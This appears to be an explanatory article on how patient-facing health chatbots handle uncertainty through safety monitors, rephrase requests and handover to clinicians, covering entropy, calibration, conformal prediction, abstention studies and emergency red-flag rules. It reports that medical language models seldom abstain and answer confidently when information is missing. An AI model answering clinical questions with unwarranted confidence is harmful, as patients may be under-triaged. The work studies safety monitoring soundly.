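# What a conversational agent can do when it is uncertain: safety monitors, requests to rephrase, and handover to a clinician

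## What are the options when a conversational agent is unsure?

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice, such as Amazon's Alexa or the chatbot on a bank's website. In healthcare, hospitals and companies use these agents to check symptoms, make follow-up calls, encourage people to take their medicines and help them manage long-term conditions such as diabetes. Clinicians supervise some of the agents, while others deal with the public on their own.

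Every conversational agent eventually receives a message that it cannot interpret with any confidence. People mistype, leave things out, use words the developers never thought of, and describe symptoms that would puzzle a doctor. The agent can act on its best interpretation, or it can do something else, which is called a fallback. One fallback is a safety monitor, a component that checks each input (or the agent's reading of it) and blocks the doubtful ones before the agent acts. The agent can also ask the user to rephrase the message, or hand the conversation and the responsibility for it over to a clinician.

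### From a sentence to a reply

The classic design for an agent with a specific task, such as booking appointments or checking symptoms, shows most clearly where a fallback fits. Engineers call it a pipeline because each component passes its output to the next. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, traces the design to a 1977 system called GUS, whose basic structure survives in Siri and Alexa.

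A voice agent first uses speech recognition to turn sound into text, a step that text agents skip. Language understanding then turns the text into an intent, which is the category of what the user wants, and "slots", which hold the details. For example, "Show me nearby hospitals" might become the intent "show hospital" with the user's location in a slot. The dialogue manager tracks the conversation and picks the next action, such as asking a question or starting a questionnaire. Response generation puts that action into words, often by filling in a template that a person wrote.

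Picking the intent is a classification problem. Given the words x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability p(d | x₁, …, xₙ) for each intent d on its list, and the program normally picks the most probable one. The probabilities add up to 1 across the list, so unless a developer has added a "none of these" category or a separate check, the program always picks one of the known intents, however strange the input.

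An error in one component affects the components after it. If a speech recogniser turns "no lump" into "a lump", every later component works from a symptom the patient denied. Another of Aftab's prototypes calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy by multiplying body weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. If a woman in her third trimester gives her weight as 154 pounds and the language component passes on 154 kilograms, the arithmetic will be correct but the dose will be about 139 units instead of 63.

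The pipeline does make it easy to add a safety check, though. A developer can put one between language understanding and the dialogue manager, where the agent has interpreted the user's sentence as a label with a confidence score but has not yet acted on it.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no step where one component passes a labelled intent to another. A single network takes in the conversation so far and writes a reply piece by piece, handling the understanding, choosing and wording together. Some voice models also take in sound directly. The model's interpretation of the user's sentence is spread over a huge number of internal values. Developers can screen the message before it reaches the model, or the draft reply before it reaches the user. They can also instruct the model to write out its interpretation as structured data first, which restores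 something like the missing step, but the written interpretation may not match whatever actually shapes the reply. Aftab studied pipeline agents and leaves open how far the analysis applies to language models.

### Knowing that you missed it, and not knowing

Dialogue researchers have distinguished non-understandings from misunderstandings since at least *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994). In a non-understanding, the agent has no usable interpretation of what the user said. *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (Skantze) also includes cases where the agent has several interpretations and no way to choose among them. In a misunderstanding, the agent has a wrong interpretation and carries on as if it were right. A non-understanding is obvious at once, whereas a misunderstanding may surface several turns later, or never.

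Misunderstandings are not rare, either. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, had 46 people book conference rooms by telephone through an automated system and labelled the 8,278 things they said to it. The system got nothing usable from 17.0% of these turns and misunderstood another 13.5%. For non-native speakers, the rates were 25.2% and 22.5%. Speech recognition at the time got about a quarter of all words wrong, so these rates should not be expected of a modern system. Still, counting only the failures the system noticed would have missed more than two-fifths of the total.

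To some extent, a developer can trade one error for the other. As Skantze points out, a program with a noisy result must either choose an interpretation and risk a misunderstanding, or declare a non-understanding. All three fallbacks depend on the second choice, because nothing prompts an agent to block, query or pass on a message it has misread without any sign of doubt. The main purpose of measuring doubt here is therefore to turn potential misunderstandings into non-understandings, though the agent will also turn away some messages it had read correctly.

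A symptom checker can be unsure what is wrong with the user as well as what the user said, and the two are easily confused. Aftab, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, trained a model to sort sentences into 25 symptom categories. It correctly classified "i can hardly breathe" as breathing difficulty, with almost no uncertainty. But breathlessness can come from a panic attack, asthma or a clot in the lung, and the model's low uncertainty doesn't indicate which. Asking this user to rephrase would be pointless, since the sentence was already clear. A clarification question about a particular missing fact, such as whether the breathlessness came on suddenly, might narrow down the cause, though sometimes only an examination will.

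### A symptom checker takes a wrong turn

Aftab also built a small symptom checker to study how it fails. It ran on Rasa, an open-source toolkit for building conversational agents, and had a fixed questionnaire for each of three complaints: abdominal pain, flashing lights in the eyes, and visual floaters (specks that drift across a person's sight). Aftab trained the language component on only 15 to 20 made-up example sentences per intent, and no patients took part. The failures below come from automated tests that Aftab then wrote up as conversations, so they show how this kind of error unfolds but not how often it would happen in a clinic.

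The bot opens with a numbered menu on which abdominal pain is number 1. When the user types "1", the language component classifies that character as if it were a sentence and gives the flashing-lights intent a probability of 0.51. The bot then asks whether the user has seen flashing lights in the last seven days. Aftab attributes the error to sparse and ambiguous training examples.

It looks like a silly mistake that any user would spot. Some would. But a person in pain who has never used the thing before may well assume that the bot has its reasons, answer "no", and leave believing that they have reported their complaint. Abdominal pain ranges from the trivial to the urgent, and here the questionnaire that might have told the two apart never opened. If the cause is an inflamed appendix, the result is under-triage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs.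 (Aftab's own word is "under-referral".)

In the other dialogue, the user doesn't pick from the menu but writes that they are worried about "some eye discomfort". The bot again asks about flashing lights. The user says no, and the bot replies that it has recorded the answer as false. The resulting record looks reassuring but omits the discomfort, so a clinician who reads it has less reason to call the patient than if the conversation had never taken place.

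Aftab attributes this to the word "eye" biasing the classifier towards flashing lights. However, the test log shows that the classifier chose a label for mild pain, and that the test counted flashing lights as the correct label. A classifier that passed this test would still have sent the user to the wrong questionnaire, because the bot had none for the user's complaint. More training data would not have fixed that. The agent needed a way to stop and say that the complaint was not on its list.

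Errors can also cause over-triage, which means sending a patient to more urgent care than the condition needs. In another test, the user finishes the abdominal pain questionnaire and types that they now want to check flashing lights. The program treats this as a "yes" to a question it has not asked, skips the flashing lights questionnaire and records the symptom as present. New flashes can be a sign of a torn retina, so the entry could send someone to an urgent eye appointment before anyone has established what they saw. Over-triage uses up an appointment and causes some worry, and it may delay care for a patient who needed the slot.

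Under-triage looks like the worse of the two errors. The one industry expert whom Aftab interviewed about the prototype agreed, because a clinician may not act in time if the bot misses a symptom. A single interview of about 25 minutes hardly settles the question, but the reasoning is sound enough. When an appointment is unnecessary, the clinician usually finds that out, whereas no comparable step catches a missed symptom.

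Sentence-level accuracy can overstate how well such a system handles a conversation. In these tests, the language component did reasonably well on isolated, labelled sentences, but the program chose the wrong next action far more often in whole conversations. This happened because some sentences were unlike the training examples and each misreading disrupted the next step.

Some of these failures do not need a fallback. Aftab recommends preventing the stray "1" by replacing free typing with buttons. Buttons would help the user with eye discomfort much less, because none of them would list that complaint.

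### Where the three fallbacks come from

Aftab and colleagues list three options in a paper they presented at a conference in November 2021. Their experiment was about measuring a model's uncertainty, and only three sentences of their discussion cover what an agent should do with the measurement. A safety monitor could filter out high-uncertainty inputs before the dialogue manager acts on them, the agent could ask the user to rephrase, or a human clinician could take control. They did not test any of the three. Each sentence cites an earlier work, and the ideas come from rather different sources.

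The safety monitor comes from robotics. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for deriving the rules that such a monitor enforces. The method starts from a hazard analysis and generates the rules automatically with formal verification (mathematical checking of every state the modelled system can reach). The paper applies it to a mobile robot arm that works alongside people. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory behind the project, describes the monitor as independent of the system it guards and its rules as statements about observable variables. Such rules are harder to write for conversation, because a sensor can measure how close a robot arm is to a worker but not whether a program has read "eye discomfort" correctly. A monitor in a symptom checker therefore has to rely on a stand-in, such as the model's own uncertainty. Roboticists face a similar problem now that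 their machines rely on learned models to see. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for these models, with applications including self-driving cars and surgical robots.

Aftab and colleagues draw on work about health dialogue systems for the request to rephrase, but the practice is older. Bohus and Rudnicky describe a rule of thumb from telephone systems, in which the system apologises and repeats the question after one non-understanding, gives more help after two, and transfers the caller to a human operator after three in a row. Asking again and then handing over was therefore already a familiar sequence in 2005, although the handover was to an operator rather than a clinician. Bohus and Rudnicky considered such rules simple and uninformed.

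The paper cited for handover, *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019), treats an AI system passing control to a clinician as a problem. The system has to recognise that it should hand over, and then correctly judge what to pass on, how and when. The paper's examples are an insulin pump in intensive care and two fatal Tesla crashes in which the driver did not take over from the autopilot. Citing it as support for handover as a safety measure requires a rather selective reading.

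A safety monitor needs to be combined with a request to rephrase or a handover to a clinician, although the 2022 paper presents the three as alternatives. Blocking an input stops the agent from acting on it, but the user is still waiting for an answer. Aftab's later thesis arranges them more sensibly. The monitor comes after language understanding, and when it blocks something, it triggers either a request to rephrase or, in critical and highly uncertain cases, a handover.

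Each of these options has a drawback. If the agent only blocks a message, the user still has no help with their symptoms. Every extra question takes time, and the user may give up before answering. A handover takes up a clinician's time, and a shortage of clinicians is often the reason for using an agent.

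## How can the agent tell that it is unsure?

To decide when to use a fallback, the program in practice computes a number for each message and compares it with a limit. One candidate is the probability that the intent classifier gives its top intent. A developer could, for example, let the agent act when this probability exceeds 0.8 and send every other message to a fallback. However, the way a neural network computes this probability can make it a poor measure of uncertainty.

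### Why a softmax score is a poor guide

The network's last layer gives each intent a raw score z, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the K raw scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. But the resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 12, 10 and 10 give the first of three intents a probability of 0.79, and so do raw scores of −3, −5 and −5. A sentence that matches all three intents well can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches none of them.

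Training doesn't fix this, because it adjusts the network to separate the known intents as sharply as possible and normally includes no examples of anything else. A sentence on another subject still gets raw scores, and one of them may happen to be much higher than the rest. Aftab and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to produce high softmax values on unseen data, and so looked for a second number to report with the prediction.

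### Monte Carlo dropout, step by step

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same sentence through the network many times, and collect the slightly different probabilities it produces.

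If a sentence resembles the training examples, many units support the right intent, so the prediction stays the same when some of them are removed. The prediction for an unfamiliar sentence depends much more on which units remain. Each thinned-out network is roughly a random draw from all the networks that would fit the training data, and wide disagreement among the draws means that the data were not enough to determine the intent. This is why the paper's title calls the model "Bayesian".

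The program then averages the probabilities over all the passes and calculates the entropy of the average:

H = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c)

p̄(c) is the average probability of intent c, and the sum runs over all intents. H is 0 when one intent has all the probability and highest when every intent has an equal share.

The invented example below has three intents (knee pain, back pain and skin problem, in that order) and four passes.

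| | "my knee is sore" | "is my wifi working" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Pass 2 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Pass 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 |
| Pass 4 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 |
| Average | 0.96, 0.025, 0.015 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.19 | 1.07 |

For the wifi question, the three terms, using natural logarithms, are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.35. Their sum is 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 (ln 3) for three intents. Any one of the four wifi passes would have looked fairly confident on its own, and the doubt appears only in the disagreement between them.

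The entropy of the average can't separate disagreement between passes from ambiguity in the sentence, though. If all four passes had given 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the entropy would also have been 1.07. That might happen with "my leg hurts", where the network consistently divides its probability between two intents because the sentence fits both. A developer can separate disagreement from ambiguity by calculating the entropy of each pass and subtracting the mean of those values from the entropy of the average. In the wifi example this mean is about 0.50, which leaves 0.57 for the disagreement. Aftab and colleagues used only the entropy of the average, and they list measuring uncertainty due to noisy data as future work.

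### What the York experiment showed

Aftab and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and that newer language models have largely replaced. They trained it on 5,661 short descriptions of symptoms in 25 categories, such as "knee pain" and "feeling dizzy", and tested it on another 1,000. They ran each test sentence through the network 100 times with 70% of the units switched off, a rate they chose because it gave the best accuracy and a robust uncertainty signal.

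The network classified 99.4% of the test sentences correctly, with a mean entropy of 0.098. The researchers then gave it 1,000 queries unrelated to symptoms from a separate public collection. The network assigned "am i connected to wifi" to feeling cold and "what casino game has the best odds" to sports injuries, but the mean entropy for these queries was 2.025, about twenty times as high as for the test sentences. With natural logarithms, the network would produce about the same entropy if it spread its probability evenly over seven or eight of the 25 intents.

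This was an easy test. Someone using a symptom checker will occasionally ask about wifi, but a symptom that the developers left off the list is more dangerous. "My left arm has gone numb" fits none of the 25 categories, but it shares much of its vocabulary with complaints about shoulders and muscles, so the network could well put it in one of those categories with low entropy. The unrelated set contained no queries of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would happen.

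The two means also don't show how well a limit would perform. A monitor misses an unfamiliar input that scores below the limit and raises a false alarm when a familiar one scores above it. Aftab and colleagues report neither rate for any limit. Fifty of the 1,000 unrelated queries could have scored 0.05, as low as an ordinary symptom, and the mean would still have been 2.025 if the other 950 had averaged about 2.13. The paper prints ten example sentences with their scores. The highest score among the familiar ones is 0.507 (a correct "feeling dizzy") and the lowest among the unrelated ones is 1.057, so any limit in between would sort all ten correctly, but ten sentences are little evidence of how it would perform on others.

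The paper does not report the entropy of the six familiar sentences that the network misclassified, which are the misunderstandings a monitor most needs to catch. It also does not report how well the ordinary softmax score would have separated the two sets. When Aftab later plotted confidence against entropy for the same data, the unrelated queries had markedly lower confidence as well as higher entropy, so a simpler check on the top probability might have caught many of them too.

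In tests of Aftab's Rasa symptom checker, which mistook "1" for flashing lights, many correct predictions had a confidence below 0.7 and several wrong ones had a confidence above 0.5. A limit of 0.5 would let those errors through, while a limit of 0.7 would block many sentences that the program had interpreted correctly. Where to put the limit depends on how serious each kind of error is, a calculation that comes later. Aftab concludes that a confidence limit is not a reliable safety mechanism by itself and recommends a richer signal such as entropy.

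That may be right, but Aftab never ran Monte Carlo dropout on the Rasa prototype. Entropy did well on questions about casinos, and raw confidence did badly on easily confused symptoms. These experiments have not shown that entropy does well on easily confused or unlisted symptoms.

### Signals from a language model

Developers who rent a large language model over the internet cannot switch its units off, and running a big model 100 times per message would be slow and expensive. They therefore use other signals.

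A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt asks for a single letter from A to D, a developer can read off the probabilities of the four letters and use them like a softmax score. Free text is harder because, as Tang and Chen (2026) explain in *OmniMed-Jev*, the probability of a string of words is not directly the probability of the decision that the words express. Suppose a model would write "heart attack" with probability 0.5 and "myocardial infarction" with probability 0.4. Both phrases name the same condition, so its total probability is 0.9, even though neither phrase has a high probability on its own. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, as OpenAI does for its reasoning models.

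Sampling avoids the wording problem. The program puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy. If the model answers "heart attack" five times, "myocardial infarction" four times and "panic attack" once, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed for each reply.

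Agreement between samples shows that a model is consistent, but the model may still be wrong. If its training data contained a common misconception, it may repeat that misconception in every sample. Using several different models helps only partly, because they learn from much of the same text. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses this problem with ProbeGuard, a method for deciding when to withhold an answer that medical models have reached by consensus over several rounds.

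The simplest method, which works with any model, is to prompt the model to give a probability along with its answer. However, the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it is not guaranteed to match either the token probabilities or how often the answers are correct.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal values to estimate whether a statement is correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements written in several styles, or registers. The probes usually ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but for one language model the best cut-off for separating the two ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A cut-off tuned on textbook sentences could therefore be useless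 on statements written the way patients write.

Conformal prediction builds on one of these scores and turns it into a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Take a few hundred questions with known answers and record the probability p that the model gave to the correct option in each.
2. Calculate a score of 1 − p for each question, and find the value q that 90% of the scores do not exceed.
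3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 then gets a set of two. A set of one suggests the model has settled on an answer, and a larger set suggests doubt. With a small adjustment for the number of calibration questions, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

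The 90% guarantee holds on average across questions like those used for calibration, not for each condition. It no longer holds if the agent's users differ from the people in the calibration data. It also requires the correct answer to be among the options. Aftab's prototype did not list the right complaint for the user with "eye discomfort", so no set of listed complaints could have included it.

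### Stated confidence in a current model

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Overconfident models let errors through without a check. Underconfident ones send cases to a fallback that the agent could have handled itself. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

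ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the number of answers altogether.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, measured the calibration of GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. They gave it 1,373 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked for a probability for every option. The model got 82.7% right, while the average probability of its chosen answers was 97.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146, the same as the difference between those two figures. The two are equal when a model's average confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin.

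A safety monitor that accepts only answers with a stated probability of 0.9 or more would have accepted 93.2% of the answers, including 180 of the 237 wrong ones (about three-quarters). It would have blocked about 93 answers, most of which (57) were wrong.

The stated probabilities still helped to show which answers to trust. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.80, and when the researchers kept only the most confident 53% of its answers, accuracy rose to 94.2%. Reported confidence was therefore more useful for this model, on these questions, than in earlier medical studies, which Tang and Chen summarise as showing that it is a poor guide to whether a model is right. To reach that accuracy, however, the agent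 would need a confidence limit well above 0.9 and would turn away nearly half of the questions.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve that trade-off. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran the same questions on Jev, a commercial model trained to output calibrated probabilities over a fixed list of options instead of text. Its ECE was much lower, at 0.063, and only 48 of its 346 errors had a probability of 0.9 or above. Yet at a similar share of accepted answers, it was no more accurate than GPT-6 Sol. On a set of 915 difficult diagnostic cases, its AUROC was 0.645, against 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol. Calibrated probabilities make it easier to choose a limit, but the monitor's performance depends on whether wrong answers receive lower probabilities than correct ones.

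### Medical models seldom abstain

A developer can let the model decline to answer instead of computing a doubt score. For 162 of the exam questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of them and Jev for 10.5%. Some questions in the full set were about an organ that does not exist.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, examined this more systematically with the MedAbstain benchmark. They made four versions of each question in two collections of medical multiple-choice questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. The researchers then applied conformal prediction to the models' option probabilities, using 30% of the questions for calibration and 70% for testing. The target was 90% coverage.

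Adding the option to abstain enlarged the conformal sets more than removing information the answer depended on, although one would expect the missing information to create more doubt. Part of the increase from adding the option may be mechanical, because the probability can be spread over one more answer. The small effect of missing information is more worrying, since patients often leave out key details. Larger models did not consistently abstain better, and worked examples in the prompt made little difference.

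Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that the model should have abstained on 38. It abstained on five of those, a recall of 13%. Its precision was 71%, which implies seven abstentions in total. It rarely abstained without good reason, but it answered 33 questions that the annotators thought nobody should answer with the information given. The sample is small, and some of the models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, but the results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

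Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the correct answer from medical exam questions, added the option "I abstain", and told the models that this was a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options, leaving the models nothing to base an answer on.

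Unlike the pipeline classifier from York, which had to pick a category, these models could abstain and still didn't. However, the questions came from exams, where a person would guess too, and a model trained on thousands of exam questions may have learned to always pick an option. The same model might abstain more readily when given a symptom checker's prompt. A developer should still test an instruction such as "say so if you are not sure" before relying on it.

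The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on three medical benchmarks and found that they abstained less often when the option expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", than when it read "None of the Above". Most of the models abstained more often when they reasoned step by step before answering. Machcha and colleagues found almost no such benefit, and the Qwen models they tested abstained slightly less often in "thinking mode". Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the model and the test, so an agent can't rely on it.

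All these benchmarks treat abstaining as one action, although a doctor who can't answer yet may need either one more fact from the patient or a colleague's help. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had three models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for more information and deferring to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patient cases and revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence. They didn't tell the models how much evidence was still hidden.

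At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 asked for more in 80% of cases, which seems reasonable, but it still asked for more in 50% of cases when it already had all the evidence. By contrast, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. These results can't be used to rank the models, because the dataset does not record which action was right and the models' settings were not fully matched. However, a developer who swaps one model for another may get a very different pattern of questions and handovers from the same prompt.

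In a real conversation the evidence also arrives gradually, and a signal computed once on a finished question doesn't indicate when to commit to an answer. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to follow a conversation between clinician and patient and either name a diagnosis or wait. To create training examples, they sampled several diagnoses at each point in a conversation and found the earliest point after which the share of correct samples stayed high. The model learned to wait until that point and then name a diagnosis.

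The model's first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of 60 transcribed simulations of emergency calls and 51.2% of 69 doctor–patient interviews. Both figures count conversations with no diagnosis as wrong. These were the best results among the methods trained on the task, some of which committed to a diagnosis once confidence passed 0.5. Training a model to wait clearly helps, but in the interviews the first diagnosis was still wrong or missing about half the time.

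### A good average can hide a dangerous gap

Most of the figures so far are averages over all questions or all conditions. Rare, urgent conditions matter most for a symptom checker, but they contribute little to an average.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked at conditions one by one. Their models, which were not conversational, used health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient had. Like the York group, the researchers calculated the entropy of each prediction, kept those with entropy below a limit, and referred the rest to an expert. This method is called selective prediction.

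The main model's overall calibration error was only about 2 percentage points. Among patients who actually had the condition, the error averaged 49 points and ranged from about 12 for some conditions to 92 for a group of upper respiratory diseases. The overall error for those respiratory diseases was 0.7 points.

Lechuga López and colleagues describe this as severe miscalibration, but the large numbers partly reflect how hard the rare conditions are to detect. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 7% chance of having it, the model is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, even though its estimate is 93 percentage points too low for each patient who has the condition.

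A prediction of 5% has an entropy of 0.20, while a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.69. A safety monitor with an entropy limit between these values would refer the 50% cases to an expert and let the 5% cases through, including patients who have the condition. A symptom checker would under-triage those patients without warning. Low entropy here means only that the model put most of its probability on "absent", which is usually correct for a rare disease.

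The main model's average AUROC fell from 0.739 on all cases to 0.705 when averaged over the range of entropy limits, although referring uncertain cases should improve performance on those that remain. Some of the drop comes from extreme limits that leave few patients with the condition, but performance often stayed flat or fell at moderate limits too. Performance tended to be worst for the conditions with the largest calibration errors among affected patients.

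Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, left the figure at 0.705, as expected, because it does not change which cases rank as most uncertain. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the figure to 0.764, although the gains varied between conditions and were seldom statistically significant.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty estimates on clinical questions also varies with the medical specialty and the type of question. A developer therefore needs to measure the miss rate separately for each urgent complaint, which takes more examples than most test sets contain. The York test set had 25 sentences about breathing difficulty. Even if a monitor handled all 25 correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

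## How does a safety monitor stop doubtful input, and what does it miss?

In the York design, the safety monitor compares the entropy of each intent prediction with a fixed limit. If the entropy is below the limit, the intent goes to the dialogue manager. If it is above, the monitor discards the intent and starts another fallback.

One sentence in the York test set is "when i'm awake in the morning i feel strange and have vertigo". The network correctly labelled it "feeling dizzy", with an entropy of 0.507. Aftab doesn't propose a limit. With a limit of 0.8, the monitor would accept the label and the dialogue manager would start asking about dizziness. With a limit of 0.4, the monitor would discard the correct label and the system would ask the user to rephrase. The user might then write "I feel dizzy when I wake up", which is closer to the training sentences and would probably have a lower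 entropy. Either limit would stop a question about a microwave warranty, which the network labelled as a skin problem with an entropy of 2.302.

Aftab expects rephrasing to lower the entropy because much of the uncertainty comes from words that the network associates with several intents. This is plausible, but Aftab measured only the entropies and did not test the whole loop with users.

The design calls for a handover to a clinician when an input is both critical and highly uncertain, but entropy measures only the uncertainty. A garbled message about chest pain could easily have the same entropy as the microwave question. The monitor needs a second signal for how serious a message might be, so that it can send the chest pain message to a clinician and ask the other user to rephrase.

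### Doubt and danger

Developers commonly get that signal by writing fixed rules for symptoms that need urgent care whatever else the user says, such as a seizure or heavy bleeding in pregnancy, or by training a separate classifier to estimate how risky a message is. Neither method depends on whether the agent is in doubt. "I have crushing chest pain" is easy to classify, so an uncertainty gate would let it through to an ordinary questionnaire, but a red-flag rule would make the agent interrupt the conversation and tell the user to call an ambulance.

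The best evidence on red-flag rules comes from a WhatsApp service in India, where nurses at the non-profit Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the program that flags emergencies for these nurses. In the old version, a language model used a list of danger signs to decide whether a case was an emergency. In the new version, called TRACE, a language model translates the message into English and picks out symptoms from a fixed vocabulary, which maps 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Then 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether the case is an emergency.

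Of these rules, 141 need no further context. A seizure, for example, is always an emergency. The other 90 combine a symptom with a second symptom or a fact about the patient. Burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only if there is also a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only in the second and third trimesters.

On 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies, the old version caught 56.5% of the emergencies and TRACE caught 81.0%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that were real emergencies, fell from 65.4% to 62.0%. Most of the improvement came from writing the clinicians' existing knowledge down as rules, not from taking the decision away from the language model. When the researchers put the same rules into the model's prompt and let it decide, it caught 83.7% of the emergencies, a difference from TRACE that could be chance.

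The separate rules make mistakes easier to find and fix. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk. It missed another woman, who was past her due date, because its vocabulary had no entry for being overdue. It also raised a false alarm when a woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs and the language model recorded that she herself had trouble breathing. Clinicians can correct the first two mistakes by editing a rule or adding a phrase, and they have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026. But fixed rules can't catch emergencies that nobody thought to list or that depend on a fact the patient left out.

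In live use, TRACE flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages, and nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary. In the test, 38% of the flags were wrong. The mix of messages may have differed between the two, but Jagga and colleagues also note that nurses make labelling mistakes under time pressure, so the live figure may be too low. They report no rise in missed emergencies, but that finding also depends on nurses noticing and recording them.

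### Classifiers that grade the risk

Unlike a rule, which needs a symptom to match, a classifier can learn from examples of whole messages. Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) made an early attempt at this in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*. They collected 2,917 post titles from Reddit, about half of them from a forum where people ask doctors questions. A nurse practitioner labelled each title as non-medical, non-serious, serious or critical.

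Abercrombie and Rieser also grade the reply, using risk levels they adapted from the World Economic Forum. The same recommendation has level I if it answers a non-serious question and level III if it answers a critical one. A developer can then set a maximum level, which might be I for a general voice assistant and II for a specialist medical chatbot. A reply with no medical information has level 0, but they point out that developers may want the system to give some information in a critical situation.

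The classifier, based on the language model BERT, recognised medical questions well, with a recall of 0.97. However, it never labelled a question serious or critical, although the correct label was serious 75 times and critical 15 times over five test runs. It graded "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness" as non-serious, although the nurse had labelled it critical. It still chose the correct label out of four about 88% of the time, because serious and critical questions made up only 6% of the test data.

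BERT is an old model, and a current language model would probably do much better on the fainting example. But there are still too few real emergencies to train and test on.

SafeGenChat uses a risk grade to choose between two chatbots. Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *SafeGenChat*, applied it to questions about HIV. One chatbot is a small language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) that writes its own answers. The other is a rule-based program with 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. It gives a verified answer or, for questions that are unsafe or out of scope, a deliberate non-answer. The language model drafts an answer to each question, and the draft has to pass four checks before the user sees it:

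1. The risk score of the question must not exceed 0.8.
2. The rule-based chatbot must already have handled at least 15 questions, so that there is something to compare the language model with.
3. A combined score for the model's confidence, its past record and the risk of the question and draft together must exceed 0.5.
4. If a reference answer exists, the draft's similarity to it must exceed 0.6.

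If the draft fails any check, the rule-based chatbot takes over. This is sensible because the language model can answer low-risk questions freely, while riskier ones are answered with text that a health organisation has approved.

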